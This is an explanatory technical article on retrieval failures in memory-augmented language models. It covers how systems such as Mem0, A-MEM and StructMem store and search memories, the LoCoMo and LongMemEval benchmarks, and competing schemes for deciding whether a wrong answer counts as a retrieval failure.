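# Retrieval failures in memory-augmented language models

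## How a memory system stores, searches and answers

A memory-augmented language model is a language model that works with an external collection of records from its past conversations, called the memory store. On its own, the language model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which is the input it processes at one time, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). If an assistant seems to remember a remark from last month, other software has fetched that remark from the memory store and added it to the context window. The component that picks records for a given question is the retriever, and the language model that writes the reply is the answering model. A retrieval failure happens when the retriever leaves out a stored record needed to answer the question, or returns unrelated ones.

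*Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example of why a memory store is useful. A user mentions that she is vegetarian and avoids dairy. When she asks for dinner ideas in a later session, an assistant without memory suggests chicken.

The obvious alternative is to paste the whole history into the model's context window with every question. Chhikara and colleagues, who in 2025 listed models with windows of 128,000 to ten million tokens, argue that longer windows only postpone the problem. They say that months of conversation eventually outgrow any limit, and that a model may make poor use of a remark about diet buried under hours of talk about programming. The point about length is weak for a light user, whose months of chat may fit in a current window. The extra computation is harder to avoid, because the system has to process the whole history each time.

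### One remark, from writing to answering

Researchers divide the work of a memory system in slightly different ways. *MemFail* (Garg, Song and colleagues, 2026) formalises it as three operations: summarising the conversation, storing the result and retrieving from the store. It treats the answering model as separate. *LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) divides the work into indexing, retrieval and reading, and includes the answering model, which does the reading. The four steps of writing, storing, retrieving and answering cover both schemes.

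Suppose that in March a user asks an assistant which airlines to Lisbon don't hand out peanuts, because her sister can't eat them. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, describe the main options for what the system stores. The one that takes the least computation is to keep the original words. Their version cuts the conversation into chunks of three turns, adds speaker names and timestamps, and needs no language model. A second option has a language model extract self-contained facts, such as "The user's sister cannot eat peanuts." A third has the model summarize the session in a paragraph, which might accurately describe a trip to Lisbon with a sister and a comparison of airlines but leave out the peanuts. Zeng, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *On the Structural Memory of LLM Agents*, also consider knowledge triples, such as (user's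 sister, cannot eat, peanuts), and stores that mix several of these forms.

Storing means filing the text under something that a search can use. Wu and colleagues describe the store as a long list of key-value pairs. The key is what the search compares with the question, and the value is the text that the answering model gets. The two are often the same text, but a system can also file the full exchange about airlines under a key that adds the extracted fact about peanuts. The search then has a clear statement to match, and the answering model still gets the original wording. Many systems also reconcile new records with old ones during storage. If the user reports in August that her sister has outgrown the allergy, the March record should change.

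In October the user writes, "Nora is coming to dinner on Friday. Is satay a good idea?" The retriever scores the records against this question and passes on the k highest. This is top-k retrieval, and k is usually small. Yuan and colleagues set it to 5.

The system then pastes those k records and the question into a prompt for the answering model. Details of the prompt vary. Wu and colleagues sort the records by date, format them as structured data and have the model take notes on each record before it reasons. Yuan and colleagues instruct the model to say so if the memories don't contain enough information, but to try its best anyway. In this basic design the answering model never sees the rest of the store, so records ranked below the top k have no effect on the answer.

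### How the search ranks records

The default method in most deployed systems, according to Yuan and colleagues, is embedding similarity. An embedding is a list of numbers, a vector, that a separate neural network computes from a text. Training pushes texts of similar meaning towards vectors that point in similar directions. The system embeds each record when it stores it, embeds the question when it arrives, and compares directions by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

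cos(q, r) = (q · r) / (|q| |r|)

Here q is the question's vector, r is the record's vector, the numerator is their dot product and the denominator is the product of their lengths. For example, if q = (3, 4), then r = (4, 3) gives 24 / 25 = 0.96, a close match, while r = (−4, 3) gives 0. Real embeddings have many more numbers per vector. Yuan and colleagues use 1,536.

BM25 is an older formula that works on shared words. It adds up a contribution from each word t of the question:

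score(q, r) = Σ idf(t) · f(t, r) · (a + 1) / ( f(t, r) + a · (1 − b + b · |r| / L) )

Here f(t, r) is the number of times the word occurs in the record, |r| is the record's length and L is the average length of all records. The weight idf(t) is higher for words that occur in fewer records, so a match on "satay" raises the score far more than a match on "is". The constants a and b control how quickly repeated occurrences of a word stop adding much to the score and how strongly the formula lowers the scores of long records. A question word that is absent from the record adds nothing to the score, even if the record contains words with nearly the same meaning.

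Embedding search can miss a record that shares an exact name or term with the question, and BM25 can't match different words for the same thing. Hybrid search combines the two. Yuan and colleagues' version pools the top 2k records by cosine similarity with the top 2k by BM25. A reranker, a second model that examines the candidates more closely than the first search did, then reorders the pool, and only the top k records go to the answering model. Their reranker is a large language model, which adds one model call per question. It can move a record from the bottom of the pool to the top, but it can't add records from outside the pool.

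All of this happens in one pass. Zeng and colleagues also examine iterative retrieval, in which the system uses the results of the first search to search again.

### Six records and a cut at three

The example below uses a store of six records, all written as extracted facts, with k = 3. The similarity scores are invented, but the pattern is ordinary.

| Rank | Record | Similarity to the question |
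|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user cooked satay for friends in June and they loved it. | 0.78 |
| 2 | Nora is the user's sister and lives in Leeds. | 0.71 |
| 3 | The user usually cooks dinner for friends on Friday evenings. | 0.66 |
| 4 | The user's sister cannot eat peanuts. | 0.52 |
| 5 | The user wants a good recipe for cold noodles. | 0.47 |
| 6 | The user's car is due for a service in November. | 0.09 |

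A safe answer needs the records at ranks 2 and 4, plus the common knowledge that satay sauce usually contains peanuts. The retriever returns only ranks 1 to 3, so the answering model receives records of a successful satay evening in June, a sister called Nora and a habit of Friday dinners. Given those records, "yes, it went down well last time" is a sensible reply. A more careful reply might include a general question about allergies, but the retrieved records don't mention this one.

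The peanut record is in the store and is correct, but it isn't retrieved because three other records are more similar to the question. Top-k retrieval uses only rank, so it doesn't matter how much more similar they are. Setting k = 4 would retrieve the peanut record here, but in a store with thousands of records, dozens about other dinners could rank between the Friday habit and the peanuts.

BM25 would do worse, because the question and the peanut record have no words in common and the record would score zero. Hybrid search would do better, at least at this scale. Because 2k is 6, the pool contains the entire store, and a reranker that connects satay with peanuts and Nora with "sister" could move the record into the top three. With thousands of records, the pool would hold at most twelve, and the reranker could help only if the peanut record were among them. The first pass of an iterative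 search finds that Nora is the user's sister, and a second search for facts about the sister would probably find the allergy.

### Mem0, A-MEM and StructMem

Mem0 stores short facts. A language model reads each new pair of messages, along with a running summary and the most recent earlier messages, and extracts candidate facts. For each candidate, the system fetches the ten most similar existing memories, and the language model chooses one of four operations: add the fact, update an old memory with it, delete a memory that it contradicts, or do nothing. To answer a question, Mem0 searches its memories by embedding similarity.

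Chhikara and colleagues also built a variant that uses a full graph, with people, places and other entities as nodes and labelled relationships such as "lives in" as edges. The system finds the entities named in the question and follows the edges out from them. It also separately compares the whole question with each stored relationship. In the satay case, a search that started at Nora could reach the peanuts along an edge, whatever the wording, provided the system had recognised that "Nora" and "my sister" are the same person.

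A-MEM (Xu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) writes longer notes. Each note contains the original text, a timestamp, keywords, tags, a description of the context, an embedding of all the textual parts and links to other notes. When a new note arrives, a language model selects which of its nearest neighbours to link to it, and may rewrite the neighbours' descriptions, keywords and tags. Search returns the k notes whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to the query's embedding, usually with k = 10. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports that retrieval also follows the links between notes, and that this step uses no language model.

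Descriptions of StructMem conflict. Garg and colleagues list it as a knowledge graph with typed nodes and edges, from which the system retrieves the part around the entities in the question. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), who built the system, present it in *StructMem* as a way to avoid such a graph. For every utterance, a language model writes factual entries (what happened) and relational entries (how people and events affect one another) as plain sentences with the utterance's timestamp. After each hour of accumulated conversation time, the system gathers the new entries, finds the fifteen most similar older ones, adds everything that shares a timestamp with those older entries, and has the language model write a synthesis that connects them all. To answer a question, it retrieves 60 entries and 5 syntheses. When a comparison calls StructMem "graph-based", it is therefore safer to think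 of linked, dated prose than of nodes and edges.

### LoCoMo and LongMemEval

Two benchmarks supply much of the evidence on how well these systems work. LoCoMo, which Adyasha Maharana and colleagues published in 2024, consists of ten long conversations, each between two people who talk about their daily lives over many sessions. Each conversation has about 600 turns and comes with roughly 200 questions. Older papers give other figures because an earlier release had 50 conversations. A maintainer who posts as adymaharana wrote in the project's code repository that the current ten are the longest of those.

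Most evaluations use 1,540 of the questions. In the StructMem paper, Xu and colleagues break them down by type:

- 841 single-hop questions, which one session is enough to answer
- 282 multi-hop questions, which combine information from several sessions
- 321 temporal questions, about when things happened or in what order
- 96 open-domain questions, which also need general knowledge

Another type of question, called adversarial, asks about things the conversation never mentions. Chhikara and colleagues dropped these questions because they lacked reference answers, and Yuan and colleagues also leave them out. Each question is labelled with the turns that support its answer, known as gold evidence. For example, the labels for a question about what car a speaker called Evan drives include turns from sessions 1 and 18. Researchers can use these labels to check the retriever separately from the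 answer.

There is less agreement on how to grade answers. The A-MEM paper scores them by word overlap with the reference answer. Chhikara and colleagues point out that a wrong answer can score well this way, since "Alice is born in July" overlaps heavily with the correct "Alice was born in March". They add an LLM judge, a language model that grades the system's answer given the question and the reference answer. Most later papers also use an LLM judge, but with different models and prompts, so their scores aren't directly comparable. *We audited LoCoMo* (2026), a Substack post by Penfield Labs, reports 99 score-affecting errors in the answer key for LoCoMo's 1,540 questions (6.4%), and an LLM judge that accepted up to 63% of deliberately wrong answers. If those figures are even roughly right, a gap of two or three points on LoCoMo is little evidence that one system is better than another.

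LongMemEval is closer than LoCoMo to how people use assistants. Wu and colleagues object that LoCoMo's conversations are between humans and that it doesn't test whether a system can recall what the assistant said or keep up when a user's details change. Their benchmark has 500 questions of seven types. Three types concern a single session: something the user said, something the assistant said, or a preference that should shape the reply. Three others require the system to combine sessions, use the latest version of a changed fact, or reason about time. The last type consists of 30 questions that rest on a false premise, which the system should decline to answer.

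The evidence is deliberately mentioned only in passing. For example, a simulated user asks for help with car insurance and mentions that she bought a car last month. Human editors checked every evidence session, revised about 70% of them and marked where the evidence appears. Most questions require evidence from more than one session, and some require six. The builders hide these sessions among unrelated ones, half of them simulated and half from public chat collections. GPT-4o grades the answers, with separate instructions for different question types. For example, it accepts a count of days that is off by one. Its grades agreed with those of human experts more than 97% of the time.

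LongMemEval's histories come in two standard lengths. LongMemEval-S has about 115,000 tokens per question, and Penfield Labs objects that this fits in a modern context window, so a model can take the test without a memory store. LongMemEval-M has 500 sessions and about 1.5 million tokens, which makes it a more demanding test of a retriever.

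## What counts as a retrieval failure

Suppose the assistant in the satay example tells the user to go ahead. The reply alone doesn't show what went wrong. The system may never have stored the remark about peanuts, or it may have shortened it to "the user's sister is careful about food". The record may have been intact in the store but ranked fourth, below the cutoff. Or the answering model may have received the record and failed to use it. A better search helps only if the store contained the record and the retriever didn't return it, so researchers need a rule for telling these failures apart. They have proposed several, which classify some failures differently.

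Garg and colleagues name four kinds of failure, including summary, storage and reasoning failures. In a summary failure, the system loses or distorts an important detail when it compresses the conversation, such as shortening "deathly allergic to peanuts" to "allergic to peanuts". In a storage failure, the system updates its store incorrectly when it receives new information. It might keep "Dan likes pizza" after Dan has come to hate pizza, or reject "Dan likes burgers" because it seems to contradict the pizza record. In a reasoning failure, the answering model has the right records but still gives the wrong answer. Garg and colleagues don't count this as a fault of the memory system.

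Under this definition, a retrieval failure occurs when the retriever either doesn't return the relevant records or returns records that are "semantically similar but contextually inappropriate". The first case is fairly easy to identify, because a needed record is either among the top k or it isn't. The second is much looser. If an answer rests on one record and the retriever always returns five, at least four will be surplus, and some will probably be unrelated. Read literally, the definition would count a large share of ordinary searches as failures. The second case needs a further condition, such as a limit on the share of unrelated records or evidence that one of them harmed the answer.

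### Four checks for each needed record

To apply the definition, Garg and colleagues use GPT-5-mini as an LLM judge. It sees the question, the correct answer, the retrieved records and, crucially, everything in the memory store at the time of the question. For each piece of information that the question requires, it works through these checks and stops at the first "no":

1. Is the information in the store? If not, the label is a storage failure.
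2. Did the critical details survive? If not, it is a summary failure.
3. Was the record in the top k? If not, it is a retrieval failure.
4. Did the answering model use it to answer correctly? If not, it is a reasoning failure.

The order matters because a record that lost a detail and also ranked too low counts only as a summary failure. The number of retrieval failures is therefore smaller than the number of times the search missed something, so it is a conservative estimate of the retriever's errors.

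The first check is deliberately lenient because many open-source systems summarise and store in a single call, so an outside observer sees only the finished store. The judge accepts any trace of the information, even if it is heavily compressed or attached to the wrong person, and the next check counts the damage as a summarising failure. If a system garbles a fact and then stores nothing, this counts as a storage failure by convention.

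The judge's prompts don't always follow this plan. One version of the storage check requires the condition attached to a fact to have survived, which the summary check is supposed to test. That may explain why the paper presents the case of Pixel, who watches birds only on the kitchen windowsill, as a storage failure. The store recorded that Pixel is often drawn to the kitchen window but lost the "only", so the stated rule would make this a summary failure.

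A bigger gap is that the third check tests only whether the needed record was retrieved, and no prompt instructs the judge to check whether the other records were unrelated. The published counts of retrieval failures therefore cover only the first half of the definition. If the needed record is retrieved but an unrelated one misleads the answering model, the checks classify the error as a reasoning failure. Garg and colleagues argue that this rarely happens in their data, because reasoning failures mostly stayed rare when they raised k from 5 to 20.

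### The five datasets and the human check

Language models wrote the test material, and the researchers checked every item by hand. Each dataset targets a particular weakness:

- **Conditional-Facts (Easy)** has 100 questions about rules. A short essay mentions that Sylas draws elaborate maps only if he has just finished a negotiation, and the question asks whether he would draw one after meditating.
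- **Conditional-Facts (Hard)** uses the same rules but spreads each one over three sentences that are never next to each other.
- **Coexisting-Facts** has 100 questions that each need two to five preferences from separate conversations. A user who likes fedoras, beanies and bucket hats asks what to pack for a week of mixed weather.
- **Persona-Retrieval** has 300 questions about 100 essays, each describing one person. About half the questions name somebody else, and the right response is to admit to knowing nothing about them.
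- **Long-Hop** has 92 multiple-choice questions that require chains of two to four facts. Carlos adores rainy afternoons, rainy afternoons prompt him to bake banana bread, and banana bread makes him post cheerful photos. What does he end up doing on the afternoons he adores?

Coexisting-Facts and Long-Hop are the hardest for the retriever because a single missing record makes the answer wrong. In the Carlos case, the retriever returned the first fact and a record about someone else's scarves.

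Persona-Retrieval fits the scheme badly. It tests whether a system fetches one person's profile for a question about another, which sounds like the second half of the retrieval definition, but Garg and colleagues list it as a test of storage. The retrieval check is also the same whether the question is about the person in the profile or someone else. For a question about Noah Brooks, the prompt still includes a check for whether the essay about Yuki Tanaka was retrieved. As written, this penalizes a retriever for correctly leaving that essay out.

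The judge applies the scheme consistently. On 100 hand-graded examples, it agreed with human graders on 358 of 364 labels (98.4%). The humans confirmed all 104 retrieval failures it identified and found two more that it had labelled as summary failures. Garg and colleagues attribute the high agreement to the short entries, which make classification easy.

That result is reassuring about the judge's ability to identify missing records in short texts. It provides little evidence that the judge can distinguish retrieval failures from reasoning failures, because neither the judge nor the humans found any reasoning failures in the sample. Agreement on labels also can't show whether the categories are sensible, and some of the paper's examples raise doubts about that.

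### Half a rule, a vague rule and a correct answer

Eldon performs a private victory jig after the guildmaster gives him a thumbs-up. A user says the guildmaster has just given Eldon a thumbs-up in a meeting and asks whether Eldon will dance now. The retriever returns one record about apprentices teasing Eldon for his modesty and another about the guildmaster's rare, curt thumbs-up, but neither mentions the jig. The answering model replies that Eldon is unlikely to dance because he is so modest.

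Garg and colleagues call this a retrieval failure, which seems right because the model had the trigger but not the behaviour, so it couldn't have worked out the rule. The retriever shouldn't get credit for finding something relevant. The case also meets both halves of the definition, since the record about modesty supplied the reason for the wrong answer. The label doesn't show how much of the harm came from the missing record and how much from the misleading one.

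Amara's case is harder to classify. She sends her old teacher a postcard only while she is back in her hometown. A user on holiday at a distant resort asks whether she would write one now. In the best retrieved record, she writes to the teacher "only during certain visits to places", and the model answers "maybe". This looks like a summary failure, because "her hometown" seems to have become "certain visits to places". Garg and colleagues nevertheless blame retrieval because, they say, the store contained enough information to recover the hometown condition, but they don't print the record that contained it.

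A man called Thorne, by comparison, builds clockwork automatons only when his motivation is at least 8 out of 10. The retrieved records show that he builds them and that he keeps a chart of his motivation, but they omit the threshold. This counts as a summary failure. In both cases, the retrieved records make the behaviour clear but leave its condition vague. The cases differ only in what else was in the store, so nobody can tell summary failures from retrieval failures without checking it.

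Even if the label for Amara is correct, the retriever wasn't the only component at fault. It found the record about her postcards, and that search would have been good enough if the record had kept the word "hometown". A scheme that assigns one label to each needed piece of information can't show that more than one component was at fault.

In the last case, a user had claimed that deoxygenated blood is inherently blue, and the model is later asked what colour blood would be if exposed to air. The only record retrieved is that San Francisco is known as the birthplace of fortune cookies. The model doesn't use this record and correctly answers "bright red". Garg and colleagues still count this as a retrieval failure and describe the irrelevant record as "harmless retrieval contamination".

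That makes sense for somebody checking the retriever, which performed badly; the answer was right only because the answering model already knew about blood. But it means that a retrieval failure and a wrong answer are separate events, so a study that looks only at wrong answers will miss cases like this one. The example also doesn't show whether the remark about blue blood was ever stored. If it wasn't, the retriever is responsible for returning the fortune cookies but not for failing to return the remark.

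### Where other researchers put the blame

Yuan and colleagues look for retrieval failures only among wrong answers, but they define them more broadly, as any case in which the system didn't surface enough information to answer the question. This includes records that the retriever missed and records that were stored with too little detail, which Garg and colleagues would call summary failures. Yuan and colleagues group the two because both show up when the answering model receives inadequate material. Their judge also couldn't separate them, because it sees the retrieved records but not the whole store.

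The definition is narrower when retrieval partly succeeds. If at least one relevant record came back and the answer was still wrong, Yuan and colleagues call it a utilization failure, meaning that the model failed to use what it had. Their judge treats a record as relevant if it could directly help to produce the correct answer. The record about the guildmaster's thumbs-up arguably could, which would make Eldon's jig a utilization failure rather than a retrieval failure. The first link in the Carlos chain raises the same problem. This definition is too hard on the answering model, which can't use the half of a rule that the retriever missed.

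Yuan and colleagues also compared their judge with human annotators on 200 wrong answers. They report 85% agreement, but their printed counts give 176 matches, or 88%. Most disagreements were between retrieval and utilization failures. Humans labeled 39 cases as utilization failures, and the judge labeled 16 of those as retrieval failures. It made fewer errors in the other direction, so its total for retrieval failures was slightly too high, at 163 compared with the humans' 154. They say that the boundary between retrieval and utilization failures is often ambiguous even for people.

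A third approach is to look for the point where things first went wrong. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *MemTrace*, add code to a memory system that records every operation it performs, along with each operation's inputs and outputs. The result is a graph that shows how a remark became a record, how later updates changed that record and whether it reached the answering model. They then define the culprit as the earliest decisive faulty operation:

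o* = arg min t(o), over all operations o in D

Here t(o) is the time at which operation o ran, and D is the set of faulty operations to which the failure can be traced. An operation belongs to D if its output is faulty, every operation that fed into it worked correctly, and the system would answer correctly if that output were replaced with a correct one and everything that depends on it then worked perfectly. The last condition is a thought experiment rather than an actual rerun, because one early repair could mean replaying hundreds of later exchanges.

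Under this definition, a retrieval error occurs when the store held the required information but the search didn't return all of it. Returning only half of Eldon's rule is therefore still a retrieval error. If the search returned all the required information, a wrong answer is a response error, even if unrelated records caused it.

*MemDoctor* (Jiang, Liao et al., 2026) proposes a similar test for assistants that remember images as well as text. A stage is faulty if a needed fact goes in and doesn't come out, and the error is attributed to the earliest faulty stage. Two of its attributions are unusual. If the needed records are retrieved but others lead to a wrong answer, it calls the error "retrieval distraction" and attributes it to the retriever. If an update leaves a fact intact but puts it in a long record that the search no longer finds, it attributes the error to the update, because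 splitting the record up again restores the answer. The four checks would normally class this second case as a retrieval failure, since the fact is still intact in the store.

The choice of definition can change whether an error counts as a retrieval failure. Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write a report on failures in Mem0, based on their automatic tracing, and they warn that the report may contain minor inaccuracies. According to the report, Mem0 correctly recorded that a user's new tennis racket came from a sports store downtown. An update then rewrote the record as "Currently focusing on improving tennis game with a new racket". When Mem0 was asked where the racket came from, its memory no longer contained the answer.

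For Deng and colleagues, this is an update error. The four checks would probably classify it as a summary failure, because the record still mentions the racket but has lost a critical detail, even though the first version of the record was fine. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule, it is a retrieval failure. An engineer who relied on that last label might install a better reranker, which couldn't find a shop name that the system had erased.

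The table applies the definitions to this case and three others. Garg and colleagues assigned the labels shown under their name for Eldon and the blood question, and the update error comes from the Mem0 report. The other entries follow from the definitions as written.

| What happened | Garg and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues | Deng and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An update erased where the racket came from | Summary failure | Retrieval failure | Update error | Update loss |
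| The retriever found half of Eldon's rule | Retrieval failure | Utilization failure, if the thumbs-up record counts as relevant | Retrieval error | Retrieval miss |
| All needed records arrived, but another one misled the model | Retrieval failure by definition, reasoning failure by the four checks | Utilization failure | Response error | Retrieval distraction |
| An unrelated record came back for the blood question, but the answer was correct | Retrieval failure | No failure | No failure | No failure |

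These definitions suit different purposes. Tracing a fault to its origin is best for repairing a system. The four checks are better for judging a retriever, because they test whether it found the relevant information that was available. The definition from Yuan and colleagues measures whether the answering model had enough information to answer, but is less useful for explaining why. Percentages from studies that use different definitions aren't comparable without an adjustment, which is usually impossible to make.

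### How reliably anyone can find the cause

Tracing a failure is hard work, even with a fixed definition. Deng and colleagues collected 1,514 wrong answers from four systems: Mem0, a plain search over chunks of conversation, a model that keeps recent history in its context window, and EverMemOS, which can reformulate a question and search again. The questions came from three benchmarks, LoCoMo, LongMemEval and RealMem. Five of the researchers worked through a shuffled list of the wrong answers until they had 40 genuine system failures for each system, 160 in all. Three people labelled each case independently, using more than ten pages of guidelines and an interface built for the task. They settled disagreements by majority vote or discussion.

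Before the discussions, pairs of annotators disagreed on between 3% and 46% of cases. Mem0 and EverMemOS, the two systems with the most steps, were especially difficult to label. The interface showed annotators guesses from a preliminary automatic method before they submitted their labels. These guesses were meant only as guidance, but they may have increased agreement.

The annotators set aside 67 cases in which the benchmark's answer was wrong or its evidence didn't support the answer. That is 29% of the 230 cases they classified, far more than the 6.4% error rate that Penfield Labs found in LoCoMo's answer key. Some of this difference is expected. A correct reply looks like a failure when the answer key is wrong, so bad questions are more common among the failures than in the benchmark as a whole.

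Automatic attribution found the exact faulty operation in fewer than half of cases. Deng and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the execution records and the correct answer, and tested two ways of exploring the records. In the first, the model starts from the messages that probably contain the evidence and follows the graph forwards. This method named the right type of error in 54.4% of cases and the exact operation in 38.1%. In the second, the model searches the list of operations by keyword, which gave 53.8% and 46.3%. When the model instead read the most recent 600,000 tokens of the log, it got the type right almost as often, at 51.9%, but found the operation in only 18.8% of cases, so it often named the right type without identifying the operation that failed.

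These averages hide large differences between systems. The keyword method found the faulty operation in 87.5% of the failures of plain chunk search, which has few places for an error to occur, but in only 35% of those of EverMemOS. On the three systems that perform a search, the graph method found the operation in 44.2% of cases, and in 58.3% when the model also had the benchmark's evidence labels and a description of the system. GPT-4.1 mini, a weaker model, sometimes mistook a distractor for the real evidence, concluded that the search had worked and attributed the failure to an earlier step. Such errors would make retrieval failures look rarer than they are.

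Rough attributions can still be useful. When Deng and colleagues used them to decide which of Mem0's prompts to rewrite, Mem0's accuracy on LoCoMo rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. An optimiser that was given only the final answering step made the system worse.

A more direct way to find the cause is to intervene. Jiang and colleagues replaced each stage's output with a correct version and checked whether the answer recovered. They traced 394 of one system's 467 failures this way, 34% of them to retrieval, and couldn't attribute the other 73. They also planted errors in functioning memory stores, so that they knew the cause in advance. These edits were followed by 267 correct answers becoming wrong. Restoring the damaged fact repaired 209 of them, but 55 of the 267, about a fifth, had another explanation, since they were chance changes or also occurred after a harmless edit.

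Chance plays an even larger role in the results of Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Self-Evolving Memory Systems Lose Their Gains*. They studied systems in which an AI agent repeatedly diagnoses and revises a memory system, so a wrong diagnosis leads directly to a wrong repair. For each failure, they first reran the question without changing anything. If the answer was still wrong, they gave the answering model the gold evidence. If that corrected the answer, they looked for the stage that had lost the evidence. They counted a failure as a retrieval failure if the retrieved records weren't enough but adding all the stored records derived from the evidence produced the right answer.

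Fang and colleagues found 117 failures in one system's starting version on LoCoMo. Of these, 31% disappeared on the rerun, 34% remained even with the gold evidence, and they could trace only 34% (40 failures) to a stage. They traced 40% of failures on LongMemEval, though there were just 25, and 26% on Mem-Gallery, a benchmark of conversations with images. Jiang and colleagues traced 84% of failures on Mem-Gallery, but the two figures aren't comparable because the studies tested different systems. Fang and colleagues also set aside answers that stayed wrong with the gold evidence, whereas Jiang and colleagues have a category for the answering model's mistakes.

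Models sometimes answer wrongly even when given the gold evidence, and these errors matter for any count of retrieval failures. Suppose the retriever misses a record, and the answering model would have got the question wrong even with that record. The four checks label this a retrieval failure because they stop at the missing record and don't test whether the model would have answered correctly with it. The idealised test from Deng and colleagues gives the same result because it assumes that every later step works perfectly. Fixing the retriever would remove the label, but the answer would still be wrong.

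## Why a needed memory is ranked too low

In the simplest retrieval failure, the answer depends on one record that is stored intact, but the retriever returns k other records instead. The needed record may have scored badly, or it may have scored well while at least k others scored better. The difference matters for repairs because raising k from 10 to 20 will retrieve a record ranked 12th but not one ranked 900th.

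Most of the cases below come from reports on Mem0 and EverMemOS. GPT-5.4 wrote these reports for Deng and colleagues from their automatic attributions, which are imperfect. Mem0 and EverMemOS both compared texts with the embedding model Qwen3-Embedding-4B and passed ten records to the answering model. The cases show how a search can go wrong, but not which fault is most common, because the reports don't include counts for each kind of error.

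### No words in common

People often describe a thing without naming it. *Rethinking How to Remember* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the Pomodoro technique, which some speakers name and others describe as 25 minutes on and 5 minutes off. The paper uses this example to criticise fixed extraction prompts, which record the same habit inconsistently, but the differences in wording also make search harder.

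Suppose a user asks who uses the Pomodoro technique. Neither "Pomodoro" nor "technique" occurs in a record about someone working for 25 minutes and resting for 5, so the record gets no BM25 score from those words. An embedding model can still match the two if it learned in training that the name and the description mean the same thing, which is plausible for a famous technique but much less so for private facts. A model could not have learned from its training text that "Nora" is the user's sister.

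In *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko (2026) measured how often the wording of a question differs from that of its supporting messages in conversations between real people. They used REALTALK, a benchmark of ten 21-day conversations with 8,944 messages in total. Its 108 multi-hop questions have 327 supporting messages, of which 294 contain text and the rest only media. After removing common words such as "the", the researchers found that 63.3% of the 294 messages with text shared no words with their question.

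That figure probably overstates the problem for questions with one decisive record. The comparison uses exact word forms, so "cook" and "cooking" would count as different words. Many of REALTALK's multi-hop questions also ask for a judgement. If the question is whether somebody behaves irresponsibly, the evidence may be a story about ignoring health precautions that never uses the word "irresponsible". Plain factual questions are likely to share more words with their evidence. Still, for most of the evidence in this set, a search using only BM25 would have had almost no shared words to match.

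### The Ferrari

A needed record can also rank below less relevant ones even when its wording is close to the question. In one conversation, Mem0 had stored that Calvin recently got a Ferrari and called it a "masterpiece on wheels". When a question needed this record, the search instead returned vague records about vehicles, some motivational remarks and other facts about Calvin. The answering model could infer only that he had got a vehicle of some kind.

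A toy calculation shows how a vaguer record can win. Imagine embeddings with just three numbers, for how much a text concerns Calvin, vehicles and Ferraris. A question about Calvin's new vehicle is (1, 1, 0). A bland record about Calvin enjoying a drive is also (1, 1, 0), so its cosine similarity to the question is 1. The Ferrari record is (1, 1, 1), and its similarity is

2 / (√2 · √3) ≈ 0.82

The detail that makes the record useful lowers its score, because it lengthens the record's vector without matching anything in the question. The user can't put "Ferrari" in her question, because that is what she wants to find out. Real embeddings don't have labelled axes like these, and their training often includes pairs of questions and answers, which should weaken the effect. But if just ten less specific records score higher, they fill all ten places and the useful record is left out.

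GPT-5.4's report classifies this case as a missing "identifying label" and has a separate category for general records that outrank specific ones. The two categories are hard to tell apart. In the second, questions about counselling services, networking plans and workout instructions retrieved general records about support, planning and flexibility that lacked the plan or name the user wanted. Across the cases, the report describes a search that gives more weight to the right person and broad topic than to the particular fact.

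Raw conversation makes the crowding worse because people repeat themselves. When Sun and colleagues searched whole dialogues for a question containing the word "career", they got many sentences that mentioned a career or a job. Searching extracted facts found the evidence more often, but extraction lost some details. More records also create more chances for a near-match. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites research reporting that embedding search returns more false positives as a collection grows, and degrades faster than word-based search.

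Three more categories of retrieval error in the Mem0 report arise when a question needs several records: a missing companion fact, an incomplete list, and a missed contrast between finished and unfinished work.

### Twenty-seven birds or thirty-two

One user kept a count of bird species. The store contained an older record with a total of 27 and a newer one with 32. Mem0's search returned the older record and one about a Northern Flicker, but not the newer count.

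Mem0 should have updated the old count when the new one arrived, but it evidently kept both. The search then ranked them by similarity alone. Cosine similarity does not account for the date, and 32 is no closer to "how many species?" than 27 is, so small differences in the surrounding words can decide the order. The results had room for ten records, enough to include both counts, so other records must also have outranked the newer one.

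This kind of miss is harder to notice than the Ferrari case, where the model has only "a vehicle" to work from and gives a visibly vague answer. Here the model receives "27 species", which is a complete, specific answer, and nothing in its context suggests that the number is out of date.

EverMemOS had a similar problem at a later stage. For questions about what was already booked or what came next, its reranker ranked older records about the same plan above the latest update. A likely reason is that people discuss a trip many times before they book it but mention the booking only once, so there are more planning records, and they often contain more matching words.

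It would be easy to conclude that memories simply fade as they get older, but the REALTALK results don't support that. Roshchupkin and Khodorchenko grouped the supporting messages by age and checked how many reached the final ten:

| Age of the supporting message | Share that reached the answering model |
|---|---|
| 0 to 2 days | 32.4% |
| 3 to 6 days | 40.7% |
| 7 to 13 days | 32.2% |
| 14 days or more | 34.9% |

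The researchers counted age back from the last message in each conversation. Ten conversations are too few to conclude much from the bump at three to six days, but there is no steady decline with age. The way the search works gives little reason to expect one, because old and new records are ranked against the same store when the question arrives, and a growing store makes both harder to find.

### The question as a search query

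Mem0 uses the user's question, unchanged, as its search query. People word a question so that someone who understands it can answer, and that wording may not resemble the stored text.

Deng and colleagues ran a test that shows how much the wording matters. For the failures in their benchmark, they searched the original messages with a hybrid of word search and embedding search, kept the top eight, and measured what share of the supporting messages they had found. They changed only the query:

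- The question alone found 59.5%.
- The question plus the system's own wrong answer found 62.2%.
- The question plus the correct answer found 70.3%.

Adding the correct answer is like adding "Ferrari" to the question about Calvin. No deployed system can do this, but the gain of almost 11 points is a rough measure of how much the question's wording hurts retrieval. The small gain from adding a wrong answer is more surprising. Deng and colleagues suggest that a wrong answer may still name relevant people or contain part of the right fact. But adding one doesn't always help. For the failures of the system that keeps recent history in its context window, it reduced the share found from 70.9% to 64.4%.

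Even with the answer in the query, the search missed about 30% of the evidence. Most of that shortfall came from RealMem, whose questions are more open-ended. The search found only 39.4% of the evidence there, compared with 89.9% on LoCoMo and 81.8% on LongMemEval.

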